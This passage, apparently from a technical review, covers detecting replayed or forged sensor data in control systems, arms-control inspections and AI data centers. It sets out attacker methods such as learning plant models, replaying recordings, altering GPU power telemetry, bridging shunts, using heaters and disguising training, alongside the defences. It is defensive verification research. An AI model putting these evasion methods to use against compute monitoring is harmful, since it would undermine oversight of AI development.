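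The other is the difficulty of modelling the machine. If the attacker reproduces the response to the signal with an error of 20%, the remaining correlation is a fifth of what a replay leaves. The number of readings needed is inversely proportional to the square of this correlation, so the test takes about 9,800 readings, or 2.7 hours at one per second. With an error of 10%, it takes about 39,000 readings, or 11 hours.

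A longer test helps only up to a point, because the defender's model also has errors. If the defender allows for these errors by keeping the threshold at half the effect of a full replay, an attacker who reproduces the response to within 50% passes, however long the record.

An attacker who sees the signal in time and has a model about as good as the defender's can compute the reading the defender expects. No choice of signal covariance or detection test prevents this. A defense has to keep the signal hidden, give the attacker less time, or make the machine harder to model.

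### How long an attacker has to watch

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask how much watching makes a good enough model. Their simplest machine has one state variable:

x(k+1) = a x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

Only the defender knows a, but the attacker sees every state and every command. He watches for L readings, forms an estimate â, and then sends the controller the output of a simulation that uses â and the controller's actual commands. A watermark would be useless here because the simulation reproduces its effect.

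The defender subtracts a x(k) + u(k) from each new reading, averages the squares of what is left, and checks that the result is within δ of the noise variance. Over a long record, the attack raises this average by

(â − a)² × (average square of the reported readings)

The attacker therefore passes if the rise is smaller than δ. In one of the paper's examples, a = 1, the noise variance is 1, δ = 0.1, and the controller's command is −0.88 times the reading. The reported readings have an average square of about 1, so the attacker passes with any estimate of a between roughly 0.69 and 1.31.

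Khojasteh and colleagues prove that an attacker who uses ordinary least squares to estimate a passes with a probability of at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where β is one over the average square of the reported readings. With the example's numbers, this guarantees him a 50% chance after about 30 readings and a 95% chance after about 79. These are guarantees, and a real attacker may need fewer.

Tightening the test raises the number of readings needed far more for the defender than for the attacker. With 800 readings, δ = 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Cutting δ to 0.01 at the same false-alarm rate takes 80,000 readings, a hundred times as many, because the scatter of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings. The attacker then needs about 750 readings for his 95% guarantee, less than ten times as many as before.

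A better test narrows this gap. The attacker's error adds (â − a) times the reported reading to each residual, so the defender can correlate the residuals with the readings, much as the correlation test does with the watermark. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, this test needs about 18 times as many readings to detect an attacker's typical error as the attacker used for learning. Someone who watched for a month could still expect to go undetected for more than a year.

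In simulation, an attacker who learned from 8 readings did better than one who looped a recording of 20. I would not read much into this comparison, because a longer recording would have done much better. The variance of 20 noise values is rarely within 0.1 of the true variance, and looping them repeats the same error. The paper also gives an upper limit on how often any learning method can succeed, but it is loose. When a is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9, and with the paper's other settings, the limit is at least 69% before the attacker has seen anything, but a blind guess would succeed only 37% of the time.

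Real machines are usually harder to learn than this one, which has a single unknown number and a state that the attacker sees without sensor noise. In a machine with many state variables, ordinary commands may never excite some behaviours, so the attacker cannot learn them. But a watermark also excites the machine, which gives an eavesdropper better data for building a model.

Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a different kind of signal to slow the attacker's learning. With machine noise of variance 1, they added independent noise of variance 9 and then 16 to the commands, and the attacker's success rate fell for a given learning time. However, the variance of the state rose to 10 and 17 times its original value. The benefit is also doubtful, because they warn that strong noise can speed up learning. If the attacker uses least squares on a long record, the two effects should roughly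 cancel, since the noise makes a given error easier to detect but shrinks the attacker's error by about the same factor. Khojasteh and colleagues also construct signals from the machine's own state that provably lower their upper limit on the attacker's success, but these signals worsen control performance too.

### Changing the signal

Rubio-Hernán and colleagues vary the watermark's statistics to try to stop the attacker from learning it. Their controller switches between three sources of random numbers with different variances and averages, so an attacker who has adapted to one source has to start again when the controller switches to another.

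They tested the scheme on randomly generated systems, again with 500 simulations. The alarm sounded more often against the eavesdropping attacker than with a single signal, and switching every 7 steps worked better than switching every 20. They do not state the median for the repaired scheme, and the earlier medians of 0.9 and 0.2 come from a different plant, so it is hard to judge how much the scheme improved.

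The three signals in the worked example also raise the control cost substantially. Two of them have averages well away from zero, so they push the machine off target as well as shaking it. If the controller uses each signal a third of the time, their mean square is about 4.1, compared with 2.6 for the first signal alone. By the LQG cost formula, using all three raises the running cost of the two-state example to about 3.6 times its value without a watermark, while the first signal alone would raise it to about 2.6 times.

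Switching helps only while the attacker is still estimating. If he already knows the controller and the machine, he can calculate the ordinary command and subtract it from the command he sees to recover the watermark, whatever its source. I would therefore treat switching as a way to delay an eavesdropper, and fix the leak in the network first.

*An Optimal Linear Dynamic Detection Method for Replay Attack in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Khazraei, Kebriaei and Salmasi (2019), instead uses a signal with no fresh randomness. The controller feeds the difference between each sensor reading and its predicted value into a small extra dynamic system, and adds the output to the command. The designer chooses the extra system so that the machine stays stable in normal operation, but during a replay the gap between the filter's current predictions and those it made when the data was recorded grows without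 limit. The chance of detection therefore rises as the replay continues, whereas with an ordinary watermark it stays constant.

In the machine with one state variable from the earlier sections, a design whose gap grows by 1% per reading, and so doubles about every 70 readings, adds about 5% to the running cost, compared with 13% for a watermark of variance 0.1. The extra system has the effect of an unstable M without changing K or L, but as with an unstable M, the commands would diverge whenever a sensor froze.

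This method also gives up protection against better-informed attackers. Khazraei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the exact model, the detector's structure, the measurements and the state estimate can cancel the signal. The commands depend only on reported readings, so an attacker who knows the design can calculate them from the false data he sends. The method suits a plant whose likely attacker has little more than a recording.

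### Changing the machine

A moving-target defence makes the machine itself unpredictable by changing some of its parameters at random, in a sequence that the defender knows but the attacker does not. Griffioen and colleagues describe three versions.

The first, called hybrid, switches the plant among a fixed set of modes, each with its own A, B and C. The attacker may know the whole set but not which mode is active, so false readings that fit one mode don't fit another. With suitable modes, the defender can also identify which sensors are sending false readings. But the switching changes the real process, so it can worsen control performance, and many plants have no parameters that an operator could safely change.

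The second version, called extended, leaves the plant alone and attaches an extra system to it, with its own state x̃ and its own sensors:

x̃(k+1) = A₁(k) x̃(k) + A₂(k) x(k) + B₂(k) u(k) + w̃(k)

ỹ(k) = C₂(k) x̃(k) + ṽ(k)

An attacker who pushes the real state x also moves the extra state x̃, through A₂(k). He can remove his effect from the ordinary readings, but to remove it from the extra readings he would need the current hidden matrices, which change at every step. Weerakkody and Sinopoli suggest building the extra system from waste heat or from electrical circuits with variable resistors and capacitors.

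This version doesn't raise the LQG cost, because the controller keeps using the original state estimate and ignores x̃. Weerakkody and Sinopoli also prove that the commands are independent of the hidden matrices, so an eavesdropper who sees only the commands learns nothing about the matrices. The drawbacks are the extra hardware, the extra sensors and a filter that tracks the changing matrices.

Suppose the machine with one state variable gets an extra sensor that reports the state multiplied by a secret gain, plus noise of variance 1. The gain is redrawn at every reading, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. An attacker pushes the state 10 units off target and corrects the extra reading using the average gain. The correction is typically off by about 3 units. That sensor's innovations normally scatter by about 1.6, so the alarm should sound within a few readings. Protection is weaker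 against smaller pushes, and a push of 1 unit would leave errors of only about 0.3.

However, with the state at 10, an attacker who sees the genuine extra reading in time can use it to infer the gain to within about 0.1, which cuts his error to 1 unit or less. Griffioen and colleagues' third version is meant to limit this leak. It adds a nonlinear term to the extra sensors that is close to zero in normal operation and becomes large and random when the state leaves its usual range. If the attacker pushes the machine out of that range, the term scrambles the data he needs to hide the push.

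Weerakkody and Sinopoli give a bound for the extended design instead of a detection rate. They consider an attacker who knows how the extra sensors work but not the rest of the hidden system, and use a lower limit on his estimation error to derive a lower limit on the average chi-squared statistic. The bound is useful only when it exceeds the statistic's average in normal operation, which equals the number of sensors. Otherwise, the attack may still pass as normal operation. They also warn that the bound depends on the attack, so the defender has to calculate it for each sequence of attack inputs he is worried about.

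Moving-target schemes still depend on a secret. A random number generator produces the sequence of matrices, and Griffioen and colleagues compare its seed to a cryptographic key. The defender should not send the matrices over the network, since an attacker who reads every channel would see them. Weerakkody and Sinopoli note that if a secure channel were available, an ordinary watermark could use it instead. The generator therefore has to sit at the plant, in hardware the attacker cannot open, which is hard to ensure when the suspect is a data-center operator who owns the building.

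## Challenging the sensor directly

Active sensors, such as radars and ultrasonic rangefinders, send out energy and measure what comes back. Because they create the signal they measure, they can run their own freshness check. Passive sensors, such as thermometers, only take in energy that is already there.

Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) describe PyCRA, a check for active sensors, in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. They had published a shorter version in 2015. PyCRA works because the object being measured only reflects the sensor's signal and cannot transmit its own. If the sensor stops emitting, the returning signal should die away, and any signal that remains must come from another source.

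PyCRA assumes an attacker who works from a distance. The attacker can beam a false magnetic, acoustic or optical signal at the sensor, including a replayed one, and may cancel the real signal at the same time, but cannot touch the sensor's hardware or software or alter the object being measured. The check therefore covers the signal's path to the sensor, where cryptography doesn't help, as with the heated temperature sensor mentioned earlier.

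This model does not cover an attacker who feeds recorded data into the cable behind the sensor. A verifier who receives the raw samples and knows when the emission stopped could still catch an unmodified recording, because its silences would not match those times. But an attacker who can see the emission stop could blank the recording at the same moments.

### Silence at random moments

The sensor multiplies its normal emission by a factor of either 1 or 0. At a random moment, it sets the factor to 0 to stop emitting, listens for a few milliseconds, and turns the emission back on. The pause must be short enough not to disturb normal measurement.

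The length of the silence is random too. One rule that Shoukry and colleagues use in their analysis divides time into equal intervals and ends the silence after each interval with a fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, the silence lasts ten intervals on average, but even after an attacker has waited for thirty, the chance that the next one is the last is still only 10%. Nobody else needs to know the schedule, so the sensor has no key to share or protect.

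An attacker who keeps transmitting while the sensor's emission is off reveals the attack. A more careful attacker monitors the emission and stops when it stops, but his equipment has a physical delay. For example, a coil's magnetic field takes time to collapse. He cannot compensate by stopping early because he doesn't know when the emission will stop.

The sensor has the same problem, since its own signal does not vanish at once either. In one example from the paper, the attacker's signal took 2 ms to disappear and the sensor's took 15 times as long, so the genuine signal could have hidden the false one. PyCRA deals with this by using a model of the sensor's electronics to predict how a genuine signal decays after the switch-off. The detector subtracts the prediction from the reading, squares what is left (the residual), and averages over the last T samples:

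g(t) = (1/T) Σ [y(i) − ŷ(i)]², for i from t − T + 1 to t

Here y is the reading and ŷ is the prediction. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold based on the normal noise. This test closely resembles the chi-squared detector, but its prediction depends only on the model and the switch, so the attacker's readings don't affect it.

Suppose the model predicts a genuine signal of 1 V when the emission stops, decaying with a time constant of 6 ms, and the attacker adds 0.5 V that decays with a time constant of 0.4 ms. After 0.2 ms, the genuine signal is 0.97 V, but the sensor reads 1.27 V because the attacker's signal adds 0.30 V. With 10,000 samples per second and a 2 ms window, g, the mean squared difference between the reading and the prediction, is about 0.03 V². That is over a thousand times what a typical error of 0.005 V would produce.

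### Recovering a reading

After an alarm, the operator should distrust the sensor, but a car's braking system still needs the wheel speed. PyCRA can sometimes separate the true reading from the false one.

The method suits sensors that measure a frequency. A magnetic encoder, for instance, sends a magnetic field toward a toothed ring on the wheel, and the passing teeth make the returning signal rise and fall at a frequency that increases with the wheel's speed. An attacker who wants to fake the speed has to add a second frequency. The spectrum then has two peaks, say at 50 Hz and 120 Hz, and the sensor cannot distinguish the real one from the false one.

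PyCRA distinguishes the real peak from the attacker's by turning off the sensor's own signal. The peak from the toothed ring then fades as the model predicts, while the attacker's lasts for as long as his equipment takes to shut down. The detector compares the measured signal with the model's prediction separately at each frequency, using a Fourier transform that it updates with every sample. PyCRA discards any frequency whose error exceeds a threshold and reports the remaining peak.

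The attacker also has to decide when to resume transmitting. If he resumes too early, he transmits while the sensor is silent and is detected. If he resumes late, the sensor gets clean readings in the meantime. PyCRA makes this choice harder with what Shoukry and colleagues call a confusion phase, in which the emission comes back at reduced strength for a random time before returning to full power. The weaker the emission, the longer the attacker needs to distinguish it from noise. Halving the amplitude quadruples his delay.

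The attacker can shorten the delay by accepting a higher risk of resuming too early, but that risk adds up over repeated silences. If he has a 1% chance of a mistake at each silence, the sensor catches him within 300 silences at least 95% of the time. The confusion phase also slows the defender's measurements, since at half amplitude the sensor needs four times as long to reach the same accuracy. The confusion phase does not slow the attacker's reaction to the start of a silence, because the emission drops from full strength.

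### Trials on a wheel sensor and a card reader

To test detection, Shoukry and colleagues built an encoder with a hand-wound coil and mounted it beside the toothed ring of a Mazda RX-7. A motor turned the ring to produce a 71 Hz signal, while a second coil produced the attacker's false signal, which swept from 60 Hz to just over 400 Hz. They varied the attacker's delay, the detection threshold and the sampling rate over more than 30 experiments.

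At 10,000 samples per second, the detector reliably separated attacked signals from normal ones once the attacker's delay reached 500 to 700 microseconds. At 30,000 samples per second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Both delays span roughly three to seven samples before the attacker can shut down, which is probably close to the minimum for this noise level. Shoukry and colleagues conclude from a survey of commercial components that a coil strong enough to carry out the attack would have a delay well above 200 microseconds. An attacker who also cancelled the true signal was about as easy to detect, because the coil causes the delay whatever the attacker's strategy.

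They tested recovery on the same equipment in more than 90 experiments. With the swept attack, PyCRA's speed estimate stayed stable throughout, while an ordinary encoder would have reported the wrong speed as soon as the attack began. PyCRA also found the right speed when the attacker suppressed the 71 Hz signal and substituted a fixed false one.

But recovering the wheel's true speed is possible only with a much slower attacker. In most cases, identifying the false frequencies required an attacker delay of 10 to 15 ms, about 20 times the delay needed for detection at the lower sampling rate. This may be because one cycle at 71 Hz lasts 14 ms, and a detector can't distinguish frequencies well using only a fraction of a cycle. An attacker whose coil shuts down in 1 ms would therefore set off the alarm, but the sensor might not be able to recover the wheel's speed.

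The goal of the RFID (radio-frequency identification) trial was to detect an eavesdropper. Many door-entry cards use RFID. The reader sends out a magnetic signal, and the card (or "tag") answers by modulating that signal with the card's identifier. An attacker who records the exchange can copy the card, so eavesdropping is the recording stage of a replay attack.

Even without transmitting, an eavesdropper's antenna draws energy from the field, distorting it slightly. This distortion was hard to see with the reader's normal 125 kHz signal, but when the reader switched its antenna on and off at random, the response with an eavesdropper present differed clearly from the model. Shoukry and colleagues set the detection threshold just high enough that a card alone would not trigger it. In over an hour of measurements at various distances, the reader detected every eavesdropper close enough to pick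 up the exchange. The researchers give no false-alarm rate. They also used an eavesdropping antenna identical to the reader's, so one designed to draw less energy might be harder to detect.

### The reaction-time race

The main objection to PyCRA is that it works only if the defender samples faster than the attacker reacts. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) supports this objection with an experiment on a medical drop counter.

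Faster sampling partly answers this objection. When Shoukry and colleagues tripled the sampling rate, the shortest attacker delay they could detect fell by a factor of three or more. They note that good microcontrollers can sample about 200,000 times per second. If the detector still needs about five samples, it would catch a delay of 25 microseconds at that rate. They also argue that physics sets a lower limit on every attacker's delay, although they accept that better hardware will bring attackers closer to it.

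I think this reply works for magnetic sensors, where the attacker needs a powerful coil and coils are slow. It is much weaker for optical sensors, because an ordinary LED can switch off in well under a microsecond and the defender would need millions of samples per second. A designer should estimate how quickly the fastest practical attacker could respond for the particular kind of signal, then choose a converter that takes several samples within that time. The decay model has to be accurate over the same short interval, since any error in it makes an attack harder to detect.

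### Sensors with nothing to switch off

Thermometers, humidity sensors and current clamps (which close around a cable and measure the magnetic field of the current inside) emit no signal that the defender could turn off. The defender can instead apply a known stimulus to what the sensor measures. A watermark on a pump command does this through the machine's own controls, and a computation sent to an accelerator can do it for a power meter. If the defender can't use the controls, separate equipment, such as a small heater beside a thermometer, can supply the stimulus.

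A verifier can challenge a current clamp by passing an extra wire through its jaws and sending a known current along it. Suppose the cable carries 200 A, with random fluctuations of 5 A between readings, and the verifier switches an extra 10 A on and off at random. By the formula for the correlation test, about 16 readings are enough for a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. With alternating current, the extra current has to be in phase with the main one. If it is a quarter-cycle out, it raises a 200 A reading by only 0.25 A.

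This test shows that the clamp's readings are live, but not that the clamp is around the right cable, because the extra wire goes wherever the clamp goes. Switching a known load on the circuit itself tests both. In general, the closer the stimulus is to what the verifier wants to measure, the more of the measuring chain it tests.

### Check sources in arms control

Nuclear inspectors have long tested passive sensors with known stimuli. A neutron detector only measures incoming radiation, so an inspector tests it with a check source, a small piece of radioactive material of known strength. Under the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an annex to the START arms-control treaty, inspectors take two background counts with the source at least three metres away, then two more with the source touching the detector. If the first two background counts disagree,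 they may take a third. They accept the detector if each pair of counts agrees to within 30% and the detector's sensitivity is within 15% of the laboratory value marked on it.

The treaty also has a test that puts the neutron source where the suspect object would be. To confirm that a missile container does not block radiation, the host's escort places the source inside it and counts the neutrons that come through the wall. He then repeats the count at the same distance without the container, and the inspectors compare the two counts.

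These routines show that the detector works at that moment, but they are weak evidence against tampering, because the host knows when the check is happening and could alter the counter's software to behave correctly until it ends. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that authentication under New START, the successor treaty, consisted mainly of such functional checks.

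Vavrek and colleagues test a gamma-ray detector using a secret series of random gain, pulse-width and clock settings. The inspector places a known caesium check source in front of the detector and records the energy spectrum at each setting. After the host has had the equipment, the inspector repeats the series and compares each spectrum with its original. An old recording of the source would not pass, because changing the gain moves the caesium peak.

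Setting the clock at random can expose software that falsifies data only at certain times. In one example, the host removes 10% of the radioactive material from a weapon, and altered software duplicates 10% of the detected gamma rays during the hour of the inspection to hide the loss. If the random clock setting falls in that hour, the software also duplicates gamma rays during the test, and the spectrum no longer matches.

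The original method requires a record from before the host had the equipment. In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) instead compare the suspect detector with a trusted one that never left the inspector's laboratory. They used three sodium iodide detectors from two manufacturers, one of them at least 40 years old, and recorded 100 thirty-second spectra per run. The simulated cheat ran on Sundays and duplicated half of the gamma rays.

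Li and colleagues' measure of mismatch should be near 1 when two spectra differ only by chance. It was about 0.6 when they compared an honest detector with itself, but mostly between 3 and 15 for two different honest detectors. The earlier study had used a fixed alarm threshold of 2 or 4, which would reject most honest pairs. The cheat was still visible when they plotted the mismatch against pulse width, because it added a roughly constant amount to a curved baseline. A cheat that duplicated only 10% of the gamma rays would be harder to see, and they leave automatic detection to future work.

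A hundred random settings spread evenly over a week will almost certainly include a Sunday, but have a 55% chance of missing a particular one-hour window. The inspector would need about 500 settings, or just over four hours of measurement, for a 95% chance of hitting that window. It is quicker to draw many of the settings from the hours when inspections are due.

### Check sources with no inspector present

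Unattended instruments need an automatic stimulus. In *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, a report on instruments for measuring used reactor fuel under water, Baldwin (2014) warns that electronics outside the pool might be receiving pulses from a remote-controlled generator instead of the detector, and would still put a valid signature on the result. Baldwin recommends running the instrument continuously and, when the signal between measurements is low, adding an automatically controlled reference source. A neutron generator can switch on and off, but a radioactive source emits all the time, so a mechanism has to move or shield it.

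If the system also chose the times at random, the source would become a challenge. Suppose the detector counts 10 neutrons per second from the background and 15 with the source exposed, and the system decides at random every 100 seconds whether to expose it. The counts over each interval would average 1,000 or 1,500, with standard deviations below 40, so the verifier would rarely confuse them. The chance that a recording matches 20 of these choices in a row, which take 33 minutes, is about one in a million.

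An attacker could place his own neutron detector nearby and switch between recordings of the two levels as the source comes and goes. Like the attacker in PyCRA, he must detect each change before he can respond to it. If he needs five seconds of counting to notice that the source is exposed, the false data will be about 25 counts short after each exposure. The verifier can add up these shortfalls, which over ten exposures total about 250 missing counts, against a normal scatter of about 27.

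## Deciding which data-center readings to probe

Accelerators, the processors that do the AI computation in a data center, have built-in counters that continuously measure their power, temperature and activity. Software collects these readings, known as telemetry. Suppose an agreement allows a site to run finished AI models (inference) but not to create large new ones (training). The verifier, the party that checks compliance, might ask for the telemetry. The operator, the party that runs the site, could record the telemetry from a day of inference and send that recording while its accelerators train a large new model.

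A good reading to probe responds strongly when the workload changes and is hard for the operator to forge. Few data-center readings do both. Those taken nearest the chip respond most but are the easiest to forge, while a meter on the site's power feed is hard to forge but barely registers a single accelerator.

### From the chip to the site meter

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route of electricity through a data center. It arrives at about 13.8 kV, passes through a substation, backup power supplies and distribution units to the racks that hold the servers, and reaches the processor at about one volt. Either party can measure power at several points along this route.

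The power measurement closest to the chip comes from a shunt, a very small resistor on the accelerator's board that turns current into a voltage. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), Yang, Adámek and Armour tested the resulting power readings on more than 70 NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the most common accelerators) with a load that switched between high and low power. On the H100, a GPU widely used for AI, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages only the last 25, so a change that lasts 50 milliseconds is missed entirely a quarter of the time. An A100, the previous generation, reported anything from 80 W to 200 W for the same short program. *PowerSensor3* (2025) also reports that NVIDIA GPUs give about ten new values per second.

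Yang and colleagues found that the readings were usually within 5% of the true power. The error on each card was almost exactly proportional to the power, so a verifier can measure it once and correct for it. But the operator can change the error by soldering a resistor across the card's shunt, and one with the same resistance as the shunt would halve the reading. Some hobbyists already bridge the shunt so that the card under-reports its power and draws more than its limit.

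Software usually reads the counter through NVIDIA's NVML interface. Anyone who controls the server's software can change the readings before they are reported, so this is the easiest place to forge them. On the H100, NVIDIA's tools by default report an average over the last second. When the load jumps, this average rises linearly for one second. If the load cycles between high and low power once per second, the average stays constant.

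Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that reports the power and temperature of the whole server. How often it updates and how it averages readings depend on the manufacturer, but it typically reports a new value about every second. The operator has the administrator's password and can usually replace the controller's firmware.

Further up, the rack's power unit measures the power used by everything in the rack, including fans and conversion losses. Jensen and colleagues say rack telemetry can take up to a second to register a jump. The site meter measures the total power used by all the racks and the cooling. The verifier can own this meter, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect a meter added to an existing site to take about ten readings per second.

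In the table, one H100's power falls from 700 W to 140 W for a few seconds. Its server draws 10 kW, its rack 40 kW and its site 30 MW.

| Reading | Who can alter it | New value | Averages over | Fall in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board counter | Operator, by changing the board | Every 0.1 s | 25 ms or 1 s | 80% |
| NVML | Anyone who controls the server's software | Every 0.1 s at best | Same as the counter | 80%, if honest |
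| Management controller | Operator, through its firmware | Typically every second or so | Varies | 5.6% |
| Rack unit | Operator, through its software | Up to 1 s late | Varies | 1.4% |
| Site meter | Its owner | Depends on the meter | Depends on the meter | 0.002% |

The site meter is still useful when many accelerators change their power draw together. In training, thousands of them compute in step, pause to exchange results, and compute again. Jensen and colleagues estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs could draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating. A probe meant for the site meter therefore has to affect many accelerators at once.

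The direction of the change matters too. An accelerator already at its power limit can't draw more, so extra work only replaces what it was doing. Only a pause or a lighter load would change its power reading.

### When the operator sees the probe

In the water tank, the controller both added the secret signal and checked for it, and the attacker never saw it in time. In a data center, the verifier has to send its probe to machines run by the suspected operator, who sees the request as soon as it arrives. Choosing a better signal doesn't help against an attacker who sees it in time and can model the response.

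Forging the response takes little skill. If the verifier asks for two seconds of full load and receives one power reading per second, the operator's software only has to add about 300 W to two recorded values. The operator doesn't need a model of the hardware, because it can run the test on a spare accelerator and copy the readings.

A response deadline helps the verifier detect faked telemetry only when producing the answer takes real work. A deadline worked for the magnetic wheel sensor because the attacker's coil took time to shut down. But an honest H100 may need 100 milliseconds to produce a new power value, while a program can add a number to a recording in microseconds. The verifier might instead set a calculation that keeps an accelerator fully busy for ten seconds and require the result within eleven. An accelerator that gives half its capacity to a hidden job would need about twenty.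 Rahman and Tajdari point to related work by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, who look for signs of training in timing and memory behaviour when neither the server nor the accelerator is trustworthy.

That calculation is also an example of a test whose result only the hardware can produce. If the calculation depends on a nonce, no recording contains the answer. But a correct answer shows only that some accelerator, possibly in another building, did the work. An operator could answer every test correctly and still send recorded telemetry between tests.

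The chip could instead sign its own readings with a key that the operator cannot extract. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists three protections this needs: the monitoring software must read the counters along a path that the operator can't tamper with, the readings must travel over a signed channel with nonces to stop replay, and the monitoring program must provide proof that nobody has replaced it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure meters, secure clocks and counters that can only count upward as possible components. It adds that the protection must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, and that this needs more research.

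A signature also doesn't protect against tampering with a soldering iron, because the chip would sign a halved reading just as it would a true one. A probe would help, because a verifier who knows that a test should raise the power by 300 W would see a rise of only 150 W and know that something is wrong. But an operator who changed the reading by only a few percent could still pass off the difference as normal variation between cards.

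The third approach is to compare the telemetry with an external meter that the verifier owns and the operator's software can't reach. If 50 of a site's 1,000 accelerators secretly train at 700 W each while their replayed telemetry shows 400 W, the site draws 15 kW more than the telemetry indicates. That difference is hard to see in the site's total power draw if cooling, fans and losses take 200 kW, give or take 20 kW.

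A probe removes most of this uncertainty. At a random moment, the verifier asks those 50 accelerators to run a full-load test. The operator adds 300 W to each forged reading, so the total reported power rises by 15 kW. The meter reading hardly changes, because the accelerators were already at full power. The cooling load is about the same just before and during the test, so it cancels out of the comparison.

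An operator who expects this could switch on 15 kW of electric heaters during the test. A meter that covers only the 50 accelerators would then show about 50 kW plus a little for fans, while the telemetry reports 35 kW. Placing the meter closer to the accelerators makes this kind of trick harder.

Without telemetry it can trust, a verifier can learn little about how much computation took place, even from a good meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the three researchers who studied site meters, shows that power draw limits the amount of hidden computation only to a range. In its worst case, where the operator can vary the hardware's efficiency freely within measured limits, the verifier learns no more from the moment-by-moment power trace than from the total energy used. The researchers expect signed telemetry, or measurements the operator cannot shape, to narrow the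 range. Their measured values come from one GPU model in one cluster, and they read the energy from on-chip telemetry rather than an external meter.

### What each channel can reveal

Three recent studies measure how well a verifier could recognise training from its pattern in these channels without sending any probe.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML counters once per second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate training from everything else. It classified 98.2% of 30-second stretches correctly, but wrongly flagged about 3% of the stretches without training. At that rate, an accelerator that did no training would be flagged almost 90 times a day, so a verifier would have to combine many stretches before accusing anyone.

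The result is valid only if nobody can alter the counters. That assumption is reasonable when the suspect is a customer renting accelerators, because the cloud company controls the server, but it fails when the suspect is the operator. The classifier accepts a recording of genuine inference as genuine, just as the chi-squared alarm accepts a recorded tank level.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge or replay NVML data, so they instead measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, taking 10 million readings per second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Most of the useful signal lay below about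 20 kHz, and accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower and probably cheaper recorder would be enough.

That probe responds only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second, so it can't measure a steady current, which limits its use in active tests. If it behaves like a simple filter, a jump in power appears as a spike that fades in about 5 milliseconds. The on-board counter gives ten values per second, so it can follow only changes slower than five cycles per second. Because the two instruments' frequency ranges don't overlap, a verifier can compare when the jumps happen but not the power level between jumps. To compare levels, the verifier would need an instrument that also measures steady current, such as the shunt meter that Yang and colleagues put between the power supply and the card. Rahman and Tajdari made a simple version of this comparison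 on a desktop machine, checking the reported power against a household smart plug with clocks matched to within half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues search the site meter's readings for the regular pattern of training, which alternates between computing and communicating about once per second. On simulated power data, their method detected at least 96% of five-minute stretches of training, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter had to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

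The averaging limit follows from a short formula. If a load swings f times per second, a meter that averages over τ seconds keeps this fraction of the swing:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging over half a second keeps 64% of the amplitude of a signal that swings once per second, and averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely. In the simulations, detection fell to about a third with either a one-second average or one reading per second. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling, so that they aren't mistaken for slow ones, would need about 3.4 readings per second.

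These results are the least certain of the three because they come from a simulation rather than a real data center. The training part uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real sites. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself. When they ran a broader set of detectors on five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, the detectors labelled those loads as training at least 97% of the time.

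The studies also tested training that the operator had disguised:

| Study | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, NVML | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, cable probe | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth (at least 98% with an added rule) |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site meter | At least 96% of five-minute stretches detected | As few as 27% of five-minute stretches detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

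The rows aren't directly comparable, because the disguises and the error measures differ. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguise reduced training speed by 28–69%, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguises needed 93–267% more computation in small-scale training. An operator who can replay the telemetry avoids both the slowdown and the extra computation, so the verifier needs a channel that the operator can't rewrite.

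### Batteries and power smoothing

Even a verifier's own meter can miss a probe if equipment between it and the accelerators, such as a battery in the rack, evens out the power. Many sites have good reason to install such equipment, so its presence isn't evidence of cheating. Generators can't follow swings of tens of megawatts within a second, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid-connection requirements that limit how much a site's load may oscillate. Jensen and colleagues say that some new data centers have failed to get approval because of the instability that training can cause.

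*EasyRider* shows how thoroughly a rack battery can hide a change. When the accelerators' power drops, the battery charges, and when it rises, the battery discharges, so the grid sees only a gradual change. If β is the share of the change that reaches the grid in the first second, roughly, then after t seconds the grid has seen this fraction of a sudden step:

1 − e^(−βt)

The prototype uses β = 0.1 per second. If a probe raises a rack's power by 50 kW, the meter upstream of the battery shows a rise of 4.8 kW after one second, 32 kW after ten and 47.5 kW after thirty. If the load swings once per second, the meter shows only 1.6% of the swing, which would erase the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for. The prototype handles 10 kW and cost about $3,500 in parts. Jensen and colleagues estimate that, at that price per watt, equipping one of NVIDIA's GB200 racks would add less than 1.25%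 to its cost.

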